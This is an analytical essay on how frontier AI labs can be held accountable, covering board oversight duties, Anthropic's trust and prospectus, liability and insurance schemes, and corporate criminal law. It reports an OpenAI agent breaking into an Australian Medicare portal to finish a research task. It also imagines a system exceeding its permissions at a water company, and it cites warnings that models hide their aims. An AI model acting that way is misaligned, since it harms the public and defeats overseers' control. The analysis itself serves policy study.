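Directors can't protect themselves by never asking about danger. In 1996 a Delaware judge considered a lawsuit against the directors of Caremark, a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million after its staff illegally paid doctors for referring patients. He wrote that directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to such problems.

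*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) applied this duty to safety. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream had killed three people. According to a shareholder's complaint, the board had no food safety committee and no regular time to discuss the subject, and managers had not passed on the warnings they received. The Delaware Supreme Court let the lawsuit go ahead because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. A frontier lab's board that never asked whether its systems stayed under control would be in a similar position.

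But a board can satisfy this duty fairly easily, because only bad faith breaches it. The imagined lab's directors had the safety lead's letter and voted four to one to release the system anyway. They would probably win in court because they knew about the risk and decided to take it, though knowingly taking a risk may be morally worse than failing to notice it.

The duty also depends on other laws. Blue Bell had to follow food-safety regulations, and Delaware judges are much more willing to blame directors for ignoring legal requirements than for misjudging business risks. So a lab that lobbies for weak safety laws also weakens its own directors' duty to watch for danger.

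The Caremark duty protects shareholders first. The plaintiff in *Marchand* sued on the company's behalf over what the outbreak had cost it, and the families of the dead had to bring their own claims. Shareholders can lose only what they have invested. Suppose a company worth $1.3 trillion could make $20 billion from a release that has a 1 per cent chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. On average, shareholders would gain $19.8 billion (0.99 × 20) and lose $13 billion (0.01 × 1,300). Directors seeking the best return for shareholders would therefore go ahead, even though the average damage to everyone would be $100 billion (0.01 × 10,000).

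### Who watches the directors?

Anthropic says in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that its legal form permits directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. It therefore set up a trust that can elect and remove a majority of the company's directors. The five trustees have no financial stake in the company.

Anthropic calls the trust "a check on how Anthropic develops and deploys AI", but the check is indirect. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trustees can't dismiss Amodei themselves. To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the new directors would then have to overrule management, by which time the system might be on sale.

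Anthropic's seven founders hold a single special share with 50.1 per cent of the vote on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each founder has one vote on how to use the share, so Amodei can't decide alone. The founders may also be able to overrule the trust. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that they can if the company's employees join them.

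The original plan let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent, a rule that *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) calls "a kind of failsafe". The required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful. Some protection against bad trustees is reasonable, since the public doesn't elect them either, but this rule lets people whose wealth depends on the company's success overrule the trustees.

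OpenAI's design is stricter on paper. Under the structure it adopted in October 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints all the directors of the operating company, also a public benefit corporation, and can replace them. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own rules allow it. OpenAI also agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that on questions of safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The main weakness is that when the structure took effect, all the company's directors, including Altman, also sat on the board of the foundation that was supposed to supervise them. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sat only on the foundation's board.

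| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the directors? | The trust chooses a majority, and the founders' vote decides the rest | The foundation chooses all of them |
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The board | The board |
| Who can stop a release? | Management or the board | Management, the board or the foundation's safety committee |
| Who could defeat the check? | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading | Directors who sit on both boards, by not using it |
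| Known use | The trust has appointed directors, with no publicly known case of removing one | Kolter testified that the committee twice formally requested a delay |

Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* names its members as Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Blue Bell had no such committee. Anthropic could make its committee much stronger by giving it the power to halt a release, as OpenAI has done with its own.

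### Five days in November 2023

OpenAI's earlier structure has faced the hardest test. In 2023 a nonprofit board controlled the company, and investors had no power over the board. On 17 November, four directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them, but they gave the public no examples.

Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, soon offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. They had a financial motive as well as loyalty, because a planned deal would have let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Ilya Sutskever, one of the four directors who had dismissed Altman, also signed. Within five days Altman was chief executive again, and three of those four directors were leaving the board.

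Altman's dismissal is an imperfect test of whether a board can stop a dangerous system. A law firm that later reviewed the decision found that worries about product safety had not caused it. The firm also found that the directors had acted within their authority, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Whatever the reason, the board asked employees to accept an enormous loss without telling them why. A board that published four bad test runs and asked for a three-month delay might get much more support.

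The directors had complete legal power over Altman but couldn't make their decision last, because the staff could leave and an investor was ready to pay for them to start again elsewhere. On Mowshowitz's reading, the same kind of alliance between leaders and employees at Anthropic wouldn't need to threaten to leave, because it could outvote the trust.

Employees can also use this power for safety. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, thinks pressure on AI companies works partly because they fear their staff will see them as the villains and leave. A trust that wanted to stop a release would therefore need the staff's support, and would be wise to explain publicly in advance what would lead it to act.

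### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, in what The Business Times called the biggest initial public offering in history. Publicly sold shares can never carry more than 49.9 per cent of the vote, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). So public shareholders can't vote out directors, whether for delaying a model or for releasing a dangerous one.

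Anthropic also warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes this warning and reports that about 94 pages of the prospectus concern risks to the business. Anthropic says in the prospectus that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so misaligned behaviour could undermine that research. It also says that some models have become better at hiding their aims, which may make their alignment harder to measure.

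Anthropic told investors that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and can't guarantee that it will get them right, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports that the company also warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. But a company that foresees this risk could decide to develop its models more slowly. David Hsu, a business professor quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, said that Anthropic was asking investors to fund a race while admitting that capability could outpace safety.

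One warning to investors is that Anthropic may postpone or abandon opportunities for the sake of its public purpose, even if this hurts shareholders in the near term. Someone who bought shares after reading that can hardly complain when it happens. The warning therefore gives the board more freedom to stop, and Anthropic can't later use the excuse that it owed investors uninterrupted growth.

Mowshowitz doubts that investors got this message. He thinks Anthropic played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. As he reads it, the company's main business plan is to use AI to improve AI, and it expects to lose to its rivals if it can't. A month later, Amodei asked Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using their latest models to train new ones. The plan and the request are consistent if the wait applies to every developer, but Anthropic has a strong reason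 not to wait alone.

Even investors without votes can influence a company through its share price. Employees who own shares lose money when the price falls, and a lower price makes it more expensive to hire people and raise capital. So far there is little sign that investors punish caution. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10 per cent on the day Amodei announced the six-week delay, although they had slid the week before. One day's trading also can't show why people bought.

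### Computers it must pay for anyway

Anthropic's contracts for computing power may do more than its shareholders to limit its freedom to stop. It has promised to pay for chips and data centres for years, whether or not it uses them. The Los Angeles Times puts the total at roughly $500 billion, including $110 billion to Amazon and $114.5 billion to Google. Mowshowitz counts about $800 billion. One of the largest deals, with SpaceXAI, will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

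At that rate, six weeks of SpaceXAI's computers cost about $4.3 billion. Anthropic needn't spend that money on idle machines, because during a pause in training it can use them to serve customers or do safety research. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it can afford a short pause.

Withdrawing a model that customers already use would be much harder. Anthropic's revenue was about $5.6 billion a month in the third quarter, by Mowshowitz's figures. If it withdrew its main products, it would lose most of that income and still owe SpaceXAI $3.1 billion a month, on top of its other bills. Anthropic warned investors that slower growth could strain its finances and cause it to default, because its costs are largely fixed while its income depends on customer usage.

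Anthropic did slow down in November, so Rosenbacke and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the capital behind these deals "will not let the companies slow down". But each new contract makes a long pause more expensive, and Anthropic may need one if its most popular model turns out to be dangerous.

If Anthropic's bills keep it from withdrawing a dangerous system, they will be a poor excuse. It signed most of these contracts in 2026, while its leaders were warning that the industry might need to slow down. Aristotle held a drunkard responsible for what he did while drunk because he could have stayed sober, and Anthropic would likewise have brought its inability on itself. It could still reduce the problem by negotiating the right to postpone deliveries or resell capacity during a safety pause, and by keeping enough cash to survive one. It could also tell the public how many months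 it could go without its best-selling model. If it could last only two months, nobody should rely on its promise to withdraw a dangerous system.

### The law a lab asks for

Labs often say that they can't solve the problem alone and need governments to set rules that bind everyone. Labs that make this argument are responsible for the law they seek, because their lobbying may affect the danger more than their own safety tests do. A lab that asks for a weak law can't later excuse its conduct by saying the law allowed it.

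OpenAI's record on regulation is mixed. In 2024 it opposed SB 1047, a California safety bill, arguing that such rules should be federal, and the next year Altman turned against federal licences too. Conrad Stosz, who used to lead the US government's AI testing centre, told the Associated Press in September 2026 that the labs were promising to set their own terms for audits and choose who would grade them, rather than asking for more oversight from the centre.

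The sharpest dispute concerns a bill that Anthropic drafted and shared privately with a few congressional offices. Politico published a leaked copy in October 2026. *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a summary by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the bill would make large developers test their models, publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Outside evaluators would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department about an imminent risk. But the government could block a model only if officials could foresee a near-term risk that it would kill or gravely injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington.

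Wiblin objects that this brake would be extremely hard to use. The government would have to explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The order would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. He thinks it is unclear whether even a credible 10 per cent chance of human extinction next year would count as "present or impending" under the draft.

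The draft's standard is flawed because it would make the government prove that disaster is near instead of making the lab show that its system is safe enough. When the imagined lab released its system, the power companies had not yet connected it to anything, and the deaths were five months away. No official could have told a judge how or when the catastrophe would happen. If an ordinary mistake by the system was going to cause it, the bill might not have applied at all.

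The draft would also stop states from requiring safety plans, independent evaluations or incident reports, which Wiblin says would undo most of the main AI laws in California, Illinois and New York. The draft lists the power to halt a dangerous model among those states would lose, but that clause isn't connected to the part of the bill that overrides state law, so as written states would keep the power. Wiblin thinks the drafters meant to take it away, since the clause would otherwise have no purpose. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in Congress, and might make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now.

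Anthropic has reason to fear broad federal powers over it. After it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk. A district court found that the government had retaliated illegally, but an appeals court upheld the designation in September. Wiblin accepts that hostile officials might abuse a power to halt models by demanding political favours. That risk justifies having an independent judge, but it doesn't justify making the judge wait until disaster is imminent. He suggests letting state attorneys general go to the same court, so that safety wouldn't depend on one member of the cabinet.

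Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* reproduces a reply posted by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had asked to see Anthropic's published proposals as a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company wants, partly because ideas such as pacing were too new. He said that federal law should override state safety laws only narrowly and in exchange for a very strong national standard, as with nuclear power and high-risk medical devices. The draft preserves state liability law and protections for whistleblowers and children. Cimino said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a lab's ability to shut down its models. Amodei conceded that the company could have handled the matter better and attributed the problem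 to communication.

Cimino's comparisons count against the draft. A nuclear plant needs a federal licence before it can operate, and a high-risk medical device generally needs approval before anyone can sell it. In both industries, the company must first make the case for safety. Congress gave these industries a single national rulebook, but also gave them a regulator that can refuse permission. Mowshowitz also points out that a company that circulates a bill shows lawmakers what it would settle for. Lawmakers will reasonably infer that Anthropic would accept the draft, even if it would prefer something else.

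In public, Amodei asks for more. On 30 November he called for mandatory risk assessments, evaluators inside the labs, and government authority to halt the development of any model too powerful to contain easily. That last test is far better than the draft's, because officials could apply it before anyone knew how a catastrophe would unfold. He and OpenAI also support three bills to tighten export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. Those bills would slow Anthropic's Chinese rivals and cost Anthropic little, so his support for them is weaker evidence of what the company would accept for itself. A revised bill with Amodei's test for halting a model would be much stronger evidence, especially if Anthropic published the text before sending it to Congress.

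## How can a lab be held to account for harm it could never repair?

Most of the rules that labs and lawmakers are debating concern what a lab must do before a disaster. If a disaster happens anyway, courts usually make the company pay. Payment compensates the victims, and the threat of it should make companies careful. Neither compensation nor deterrence works well for a catastrophe, because a company can't pay more than it owns, and after human extinction there would be no courts to make it pay.

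Lawyers call someone who can't pay the full damages "judgment-proof". Shavell (1986) analysed how this affects behaviour in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether an accident makes him liable for $30,000 or $100,000. Similarly, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars of damage, even though it would have chosen something safer if it had to bear the whole loss. It may then also spend too little on the plant's safety.

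Suppose a lab's release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million. But if the lab is worth $1 trillion, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. A $50 million precaution that removed the risk would prevent more expected harm than it cost, but the lab would expect to lose money by paying for it.

### Paying for near misses

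Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants courts to make a lab pay for the risk of irreparable harm while it still exists and has the money. In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, he proposes that courts add punitive damages to the victim's compensation after a near miss, a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse.

Suppose that a month before the blackout, one copy of the lab's system had exceeded its permissions at one water company and left a town without water for two days, costing the town $20 million. Under Weil's proposal, the lab would pay for the town's losses and for the risk it had taken of causing a far larger disaster.

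In the example of the $10 trillion loss, the lab's expected liability covers only $10 million of the $100 million in expected harm, which leaves $90 million uncovered. If the same conduct causes a near miss once in 100 times, punitive damages of $9 billion per near miss would make up the difference (0.01 × $9 billion = $90 million). The lab would then have the right incentive before anyone knew whether a catastrophe would follow.

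Weil would add these damages only to the extent that the precautions needed to prevent the small harm would also have reduced the risk of the large one. Finding out why the system ignored its permissions would have protected both the town and the wider network, but stopping a chatbot from libelling someone probably wouldn't have protected either.

The scheme depends on near misses being much more common than catastrophes.

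| How often the conduct causes a near miss | Punitive damages needed each time | Could a $1 trillion lab pay? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $9 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 1,000 | $90 billion | Yes |
| 1 in 10,000 | $900 billion | Barely |
| 1 in 100,000 | $9 trillion | No |

Weil accepts this limit. He told a reader of his summary, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that the proposal wouldn't work very well if the people running labs expected few warnings before a catastrophe.

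Damages for risking extinction would exceed what a lab could pay even if the risk were very small. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, which makes eight billion lives worth $80,000 trillion. A one in a million chance of losing them all is therefore an expected loss of $80 billion. If taking that risk led to a near miss one time in 100, the damages for each near miss would have to be $8 trillion. A lab worth $1 trillion that lost everything after each near miss would cover an extinction risk of only about one in 8 million. The threat of bankruptcy would still make most companies more careful, but it is too small a penalty for the far larger risks that some lab leaders describe. A government should prohibit risks of that size, because no lab could pay for them.

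### What would a jury have to guess?

Victims already have trouble winning an ordinary negligence case because they must identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented their injury. Weil says that not building the system at all doesn't count as one, so he would make labs strictly liable. He points out in *Your AI Breaks It?* that the law already treats people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers this way.

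Strict liability removes the need to prove fault, but the victims still have to prove that the system caused the harm. One company may train a model, a second adapt it and a third sell it. Weil thinks the victims might be able to sue all three. In most American states they could collect the full damages from any one of the companies found liable, which could then recover part of the money from the others. The victims would also need records of what the system did, which the companies hold.

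The size of a disaster that never happened is the hardest thing to prove. Weil expects each side to bring experts, and he wants the jury to decide what the lab should have thought the risk was when it acted, without giving too much weight to the failure that followed. He admits there may be no single right answer, but thinks a jury can pick a figure from the range a reasonable person might have reached. That range could be very wide. In the same example, damages per near miss would be $90 billion if the risk were 1 in 10,000 and $900 million if it were 1 in 1 million.

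Weil replies that juries needn't be accurate, as long as they don't consistently award too much or too little. A lab that expects to pay the right amount on average will take the right amount of care. But this fails when awards approach the lab's total worth. Suppose the right award is $900 billion, and half of all juries award $300 billion and the other half $1.5 trillion. The average award is correct, but a lab worth $1 trillion can't pay the larger one in full, so its average payment is only $650 billion.

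American law would also have to change a lot. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and courts have never based them on harms that didn't occur. The US Supreme Court has said that few awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will be constitutional. The $9 billion in the example is 450 times the town's $20 million. Legislation could remove the recklessness requirement, but it couldn't simply waive the constitutional limit.

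Large damages also give labs a reason to hide near misses. If only one in three came to light, the damages for each one discovered would have to be $27 billion to have the same effect, which would make hiding them more tempting. A lab might also train its systems to avoid small, embarrassing failures without making a catastrophe any less likely, a danger Weil acknowledges. One way to counter concealment is to reward whistleblowers. According to KSAT's *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (2026), New York City is considering a law that would give them part of the fines that AI companies pay. Even 1 per cent of $9 billion would be $90 million, which might persuade an engineer to risk her career.

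### Strict liability or compulsory insurance?

Shavell found that strict liability can produce less care than negligence when a company can't pay in full, even though strict liability seems tougher. Suppose a precaution costs the lab $8 million and halves the 1 in 100,000 risk. The table shows the total expected cost with and without the precaution, in millions of dollars.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
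|---|---|---|
| Cost to society | 100 | 8 + 50 = 58 |
| Cost to the lab under strict liability | 10 | 8 + 5 = 13 |
| Cost to the lab under negligence, if courts require the precaution | 10 | 8 |

Taking the precaution saves the lab money under a negligence rule, because a company that takes proper care owes nothing, but loses it money under strict liability.

This is a real advantage of negligence, but only when courts know what proper care is, and for frontier AI often nobody does. Negligence also gives a lab no reason to ask whether it should build a system that stays dangerous even with every known precaution. It therefore makes sense to require the precautions that experts understand and apply strict liability to the remaining risk. Weil's *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) accepts rules requiring precautions as long as they don't replace liability. It responds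 to three writers who thought liability should mostly fill gaps until proper regulation arrives.

Compulsory insurance would let victims collect more than the lab owns. Weil wants the required cover to grow with a system's dangerous capabilities, so that a lab couldn't train or release a system until it had persuaded an insurer that the risk was acceptable. The insurer would have its own money at stake and would be more cautious than the lab. Labs are unlikely to buy enough cover voluntarily. If Shavell's man with $30,000 bought $100,000 of insurance, seven-tenths of his premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear.

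Insurance can also make companies careless. Unless insurers can see how careful a lab is and set its premium accordingly, a fully insured lab gains nothing by spending money on safety. In Shavell's model, such a lab takes no care. An insurer would therefore need access much like METR's at Anthropic, and the expertise to use it.

Weil says that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, which at $10 million a life would cover about 1,000 deaths, but the blackout killed two million people. An insurer would charge nothing for the risk of extinction, because it would never have to pay out. Combining insurance with Weil's punitive damages would help, since the insurer would have to pay after near misses and would charge for them in advance. But that works only if the policy covers punitive damages, and some American states don't allow insurance to cover them.

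Another proposal would make rival labs cover any damages that the lab responsible for a disaster couldn't pay. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, estimated from figures such as its computing power and AI revenue (Oxford Law Blogs, 2025). Banks in the United States pay for deposit insurance in a similar way. A lab that says careless rivals force it to race would then have a financial reason to report them. But five companies worth $1 trillion each could pay at most $5 trillion in total, a quarter of the $20 trillion that the blackout's deaths would cost by the regulators' figure.

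### Who pays a company's fine?

Even if money can't repair the harm, a court can still punish the company. But when a company is fined, its shareholders lose money, its employees may lose their jobs, and its customers may pay more. The lab's receptionist could lose her bonus even though she had nothing to do with the release.

The objection that a fine hurts innocent employees is weaker than it seems. A fine may cost a lab's receptionist money, but it doesn't declare her guilty, just as fining a parent hurts the family without declaring them guilty. Shareholders have even less to complain about, since they stood to profit from the risk. A better objection is that the executives who made the decision may lose little, or may have already left. But courts can also confiscate profits, appoint an outside monitor or ban a company from an activity. A lab that competes to be first might fear a six-month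 ban on training far more than a fine, and the ban would also reduce the danger.

To convict a company of a serious crime, a court usually has to find that it had a guilty state of mind. English law traditionally looked for that state of mind in a few senior people. In a 1971 case, the House of Lords held that a store manager's fault was not the fault of his employer, the supermarket chain Tesco, because he wasn't part of its "directing mind". This rule favours large companies, whose top managers are further from the details. In 1987, an American appeals court instead let jurors combine what a bank's employees knew. In the imagined lab, one team might know about the four bad runs while another knew that customers would connect the system to water supplies, and under the American approach the lab would count as knowing both.

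Australia's federal criminal code also lets a court attribute intention, as distinct from knowledge, to a company whose culture encouraged or tolerated the offence. The legal scholar Elise Bant goes further and argues that a company's systems show what it intends. Suppose a lab's release software treats every unexplained test failure as a bug unless someone proves otherwise within two days. The lab has set up its software to ignore warnings, even if nobody there decided to ignore a particular one. Bant's argument fits French's view that a company acts through its decision procedures. It works less well when a procedure has an effect nobody expected, unless the company keeps using the procedure after learning of that effect.

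### Punishing the person in charge

Shavell noted that people who would take too little care if they could lose only their assets might take more if they could also go to prison. An executive's guilt can be hard to prove because she can say she left the matter to others. The US Supreme Court limited this defence in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rats in a Baltimore warehouse, and signs of them again a few months later. Park had asked his staff about the first inspection, and they told him they were dealing with it. The court upheld his conviction under food safety law because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and hadn't done so.

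Under the responsible corporate officer doctrine, prosecutors needn't prove that an officer knew about a violation, though she can defend herself by showing that she was powerless to prevent it. In United States v. Park, the president of a supermarket chain was convicted and fined a total of $250 because food was stored in a rodent-infested warehouse. Park had known of similar problems at another warehouse, so he had reason to doubt that he could rely on his staff.

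The doctrine's fairness depends partly on the fine being small. People who accept well-paid control over a danger can reasonably face a modest penalty, even without proof that they knowingly did wrong. Sending them to prison is much harder to justify without at least gross negligence. Whether an executive was reckless doesn't depend on how many people died, even though a disaster that kills two million people will create demands for long sentences.

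Punishing an executive becomes scapegoating when it lets others who are equally or more to blame escape. In the imagined lab, the chief executive read both reports and proposed the release, so a court could punish him justly. If the safety lead signed under protest, the doctrine might still cover him, because he too had the power to stop the release. But if he were the only person convicted, safety staff elsewhere would learn not to put their objections in writing. A court can guard against this by asking whether the release would have gone ahead with someone else in the defendant's post. If it would have, the court should also examine the company's procedures and the people who designed them.

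The threat of prison has the same weakness as the threat of damages, because no one would be left to enforce it after extinction. So the law would have to punish people for creating the risk. The *Model Penal Code* already has an offence of recklessly endangering another person, which doesn't require that anyone get hurt. But it is only a misdemeanour, the less serious class of crime, which seems inadequate when the risk is human extinction.

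### What the law provides now

Existing penalties are much milder. The European Union can fine the maker of a general-purpose AI model up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Three per cent is about 11 days' sales, or roughly $2 billion at Anthropic's recent revenue rate. Illinois requires outside audits of large developers, which could give plaintiffs evidence they would otherwise struggle to get. The White House agreement that leading companies signed in September 2026 is voluntary, and KSAT reports that it largely lets them police themselves.

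Australia is considering stronger measures after an OpenAI agent broke into a government website. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that the government plans to introduce AI legislation in 2027 that would make breach reporting mandatory and create a regulator able to impose significant penalties. The government is also studying a criminal offence of "failure to prevent", according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Britain has such an offence for bribery. If someone acting for a company pays a bribe to benefit it, the company is guilty unless it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

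An offence of this kind would suit AI because it doesn't require intent to harm. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) describes a user who gives an agent a lawful task, which the agent commits a crime to complete. The user may have had no criminal intent, and the law doesn't recognise the agent as having any. Krook argues that developers should face strict liability offences for harm to the public. The Australian breach was almost exactly the case he describes, since somebody had asked the agent to research medical spending.

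### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament. Early on 19 June, the agent tried to get non-public data from a health institute and failed. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme, and took both public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

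OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past runs. At 2.42 am Australian time on 10 September, the company emailed an address where the public can report security flaws. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email.

The two delays deserve different judgements. For the first 54 days OpenAI apparently didn't know about the breach, so the question is whether it should have been watching its agents more closely. For the next 29 days it knew and said nothing. At an inquiry in Sydney on 6 October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. That might excuse a delay of a day or two, but the portal's flaw was still there for other attackers to find, and OpenAI could easily have sent a short warning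 that something had happened.

Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. OpenAI deserves some credit for this, since it could have stayed silent. The case also shows how much a scheme like Weil's would depend on labs reporting themselves. Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. Protecting them from fines is sensible, but victims should still receive full compensation.

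Head Topics reports that the hack broke no current Australian law and that OpenAI is not expected to face any consequences for it. No court has ruled on whether the hack was legal. The police did not open an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime.

### "I don't know"

The day before Kwon's testimony, four companies appeared before the New York City Council. Ya Libnan's *AI researcher warns ‘we are racing to build and grow our own adversary’* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed to come only after the council threatened to subpoena them. SpaceXAI did not appear even after receiving a subpoena.

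Julie Menin, the council's speaker, asked each company to quantify the risk in the worst case. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI said she didn't know, and it didn't matter whether the chance of catastrophe was 1, 10 or 20 per cent, because "None of these levels is remotely acceptable". She added that labs shouldn't train models without an extremely strong case that people can keep them under control. Menin called the answer "flippant at best" and concluded that no company there could quantify the risk.

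Dwyer's standard is a good one, and a made-up percentage would not have helped the council. But the number matters, because a lab can't claim to have an extremely strong case if it has no idea how much risk remains. She could have given a range for the risk from OpenAI's latest model, explained where it came from and said what result would stop the next one. Anthropic's witness gave no figure either, although Amodei had publicly put the chance of disastrous outcomes at 25 per cent.

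A lab also has a legal reason to avoid giving a numerical estimate, because a plaintiff could quote it in court. Weil's scheme would make that reason much stronger. Courts could remove this incentive by letting a jury adopt the highest reasonable estimate whenever a lab had not written down its own.

Menin also got no direct answer about who is liable when an AI model kills someone. Alice Friend of Google said "if it's illegal without AI, it's still illegal with AI". The Medicare breach makes this doubtful. A person who broke into the portal to take the same data could expect the police to investigate.

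### A company's apology

"We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon told the Australian inquiry, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*. "We are sorry." People apologise partly to acknowledge a wrong and commit themselves to acting differently, and a company can do both even if it can't feel sorry. In *I Was Wrong* (2008), the philosopher Nick Smith argues that a full apology includes an accurate account of what happened, acceptance of blame, redress, and a promise to reform that the wrongdoer keeps. Outsiders can check all of these without judging whether the company feels remorse.

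By these standards, OpenAI's apology was better than most. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon says that the breach shouldn't have happened and that contacting only technical staff was a mistake. There is also some evidence of reform, since OpenAI told the New South Wales government about another hack there within 48 hours of discovering it.

The apology also had weaknesses. It came after the prime minister had made the breach public, so it doesn't show what OpenAI would have done without public scrutiny. Altman declined to attend, although he has more power than Kwon to commit the company. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations spend more on protecting their websites, which was sound advice but didn't belong in an apology from the company responsible for the breach.

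Altman had made the apology harder to accept two days earlier. Dugan's *NYC Lawmakers Grill AI Executives and Former Employees as City Weighs Guardrails* reports that he told Politico the world should "accept some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits. An apology for one breach can still be sincere even if the company expects others, just as a hospital can apologise for an error without promising never to make another. But the company has to say which harms it considers acceptable, and let the people who would suffer them refuse. A lab can't sincerely apologise for endangering everyone while it continues to do so without a good enough reason. It would first have to stop, or show why the risk was justified.

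Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI would support a law requiring labs to report such breaches. That support is a stronger sign of sincerity than his words of regret, because the law would not let OpenAI choose to stay silent. It will be a stronger sign still if OpenAI continues to support the law once the Australian government has set a short deadline for reporting and a large penalty for missing it.
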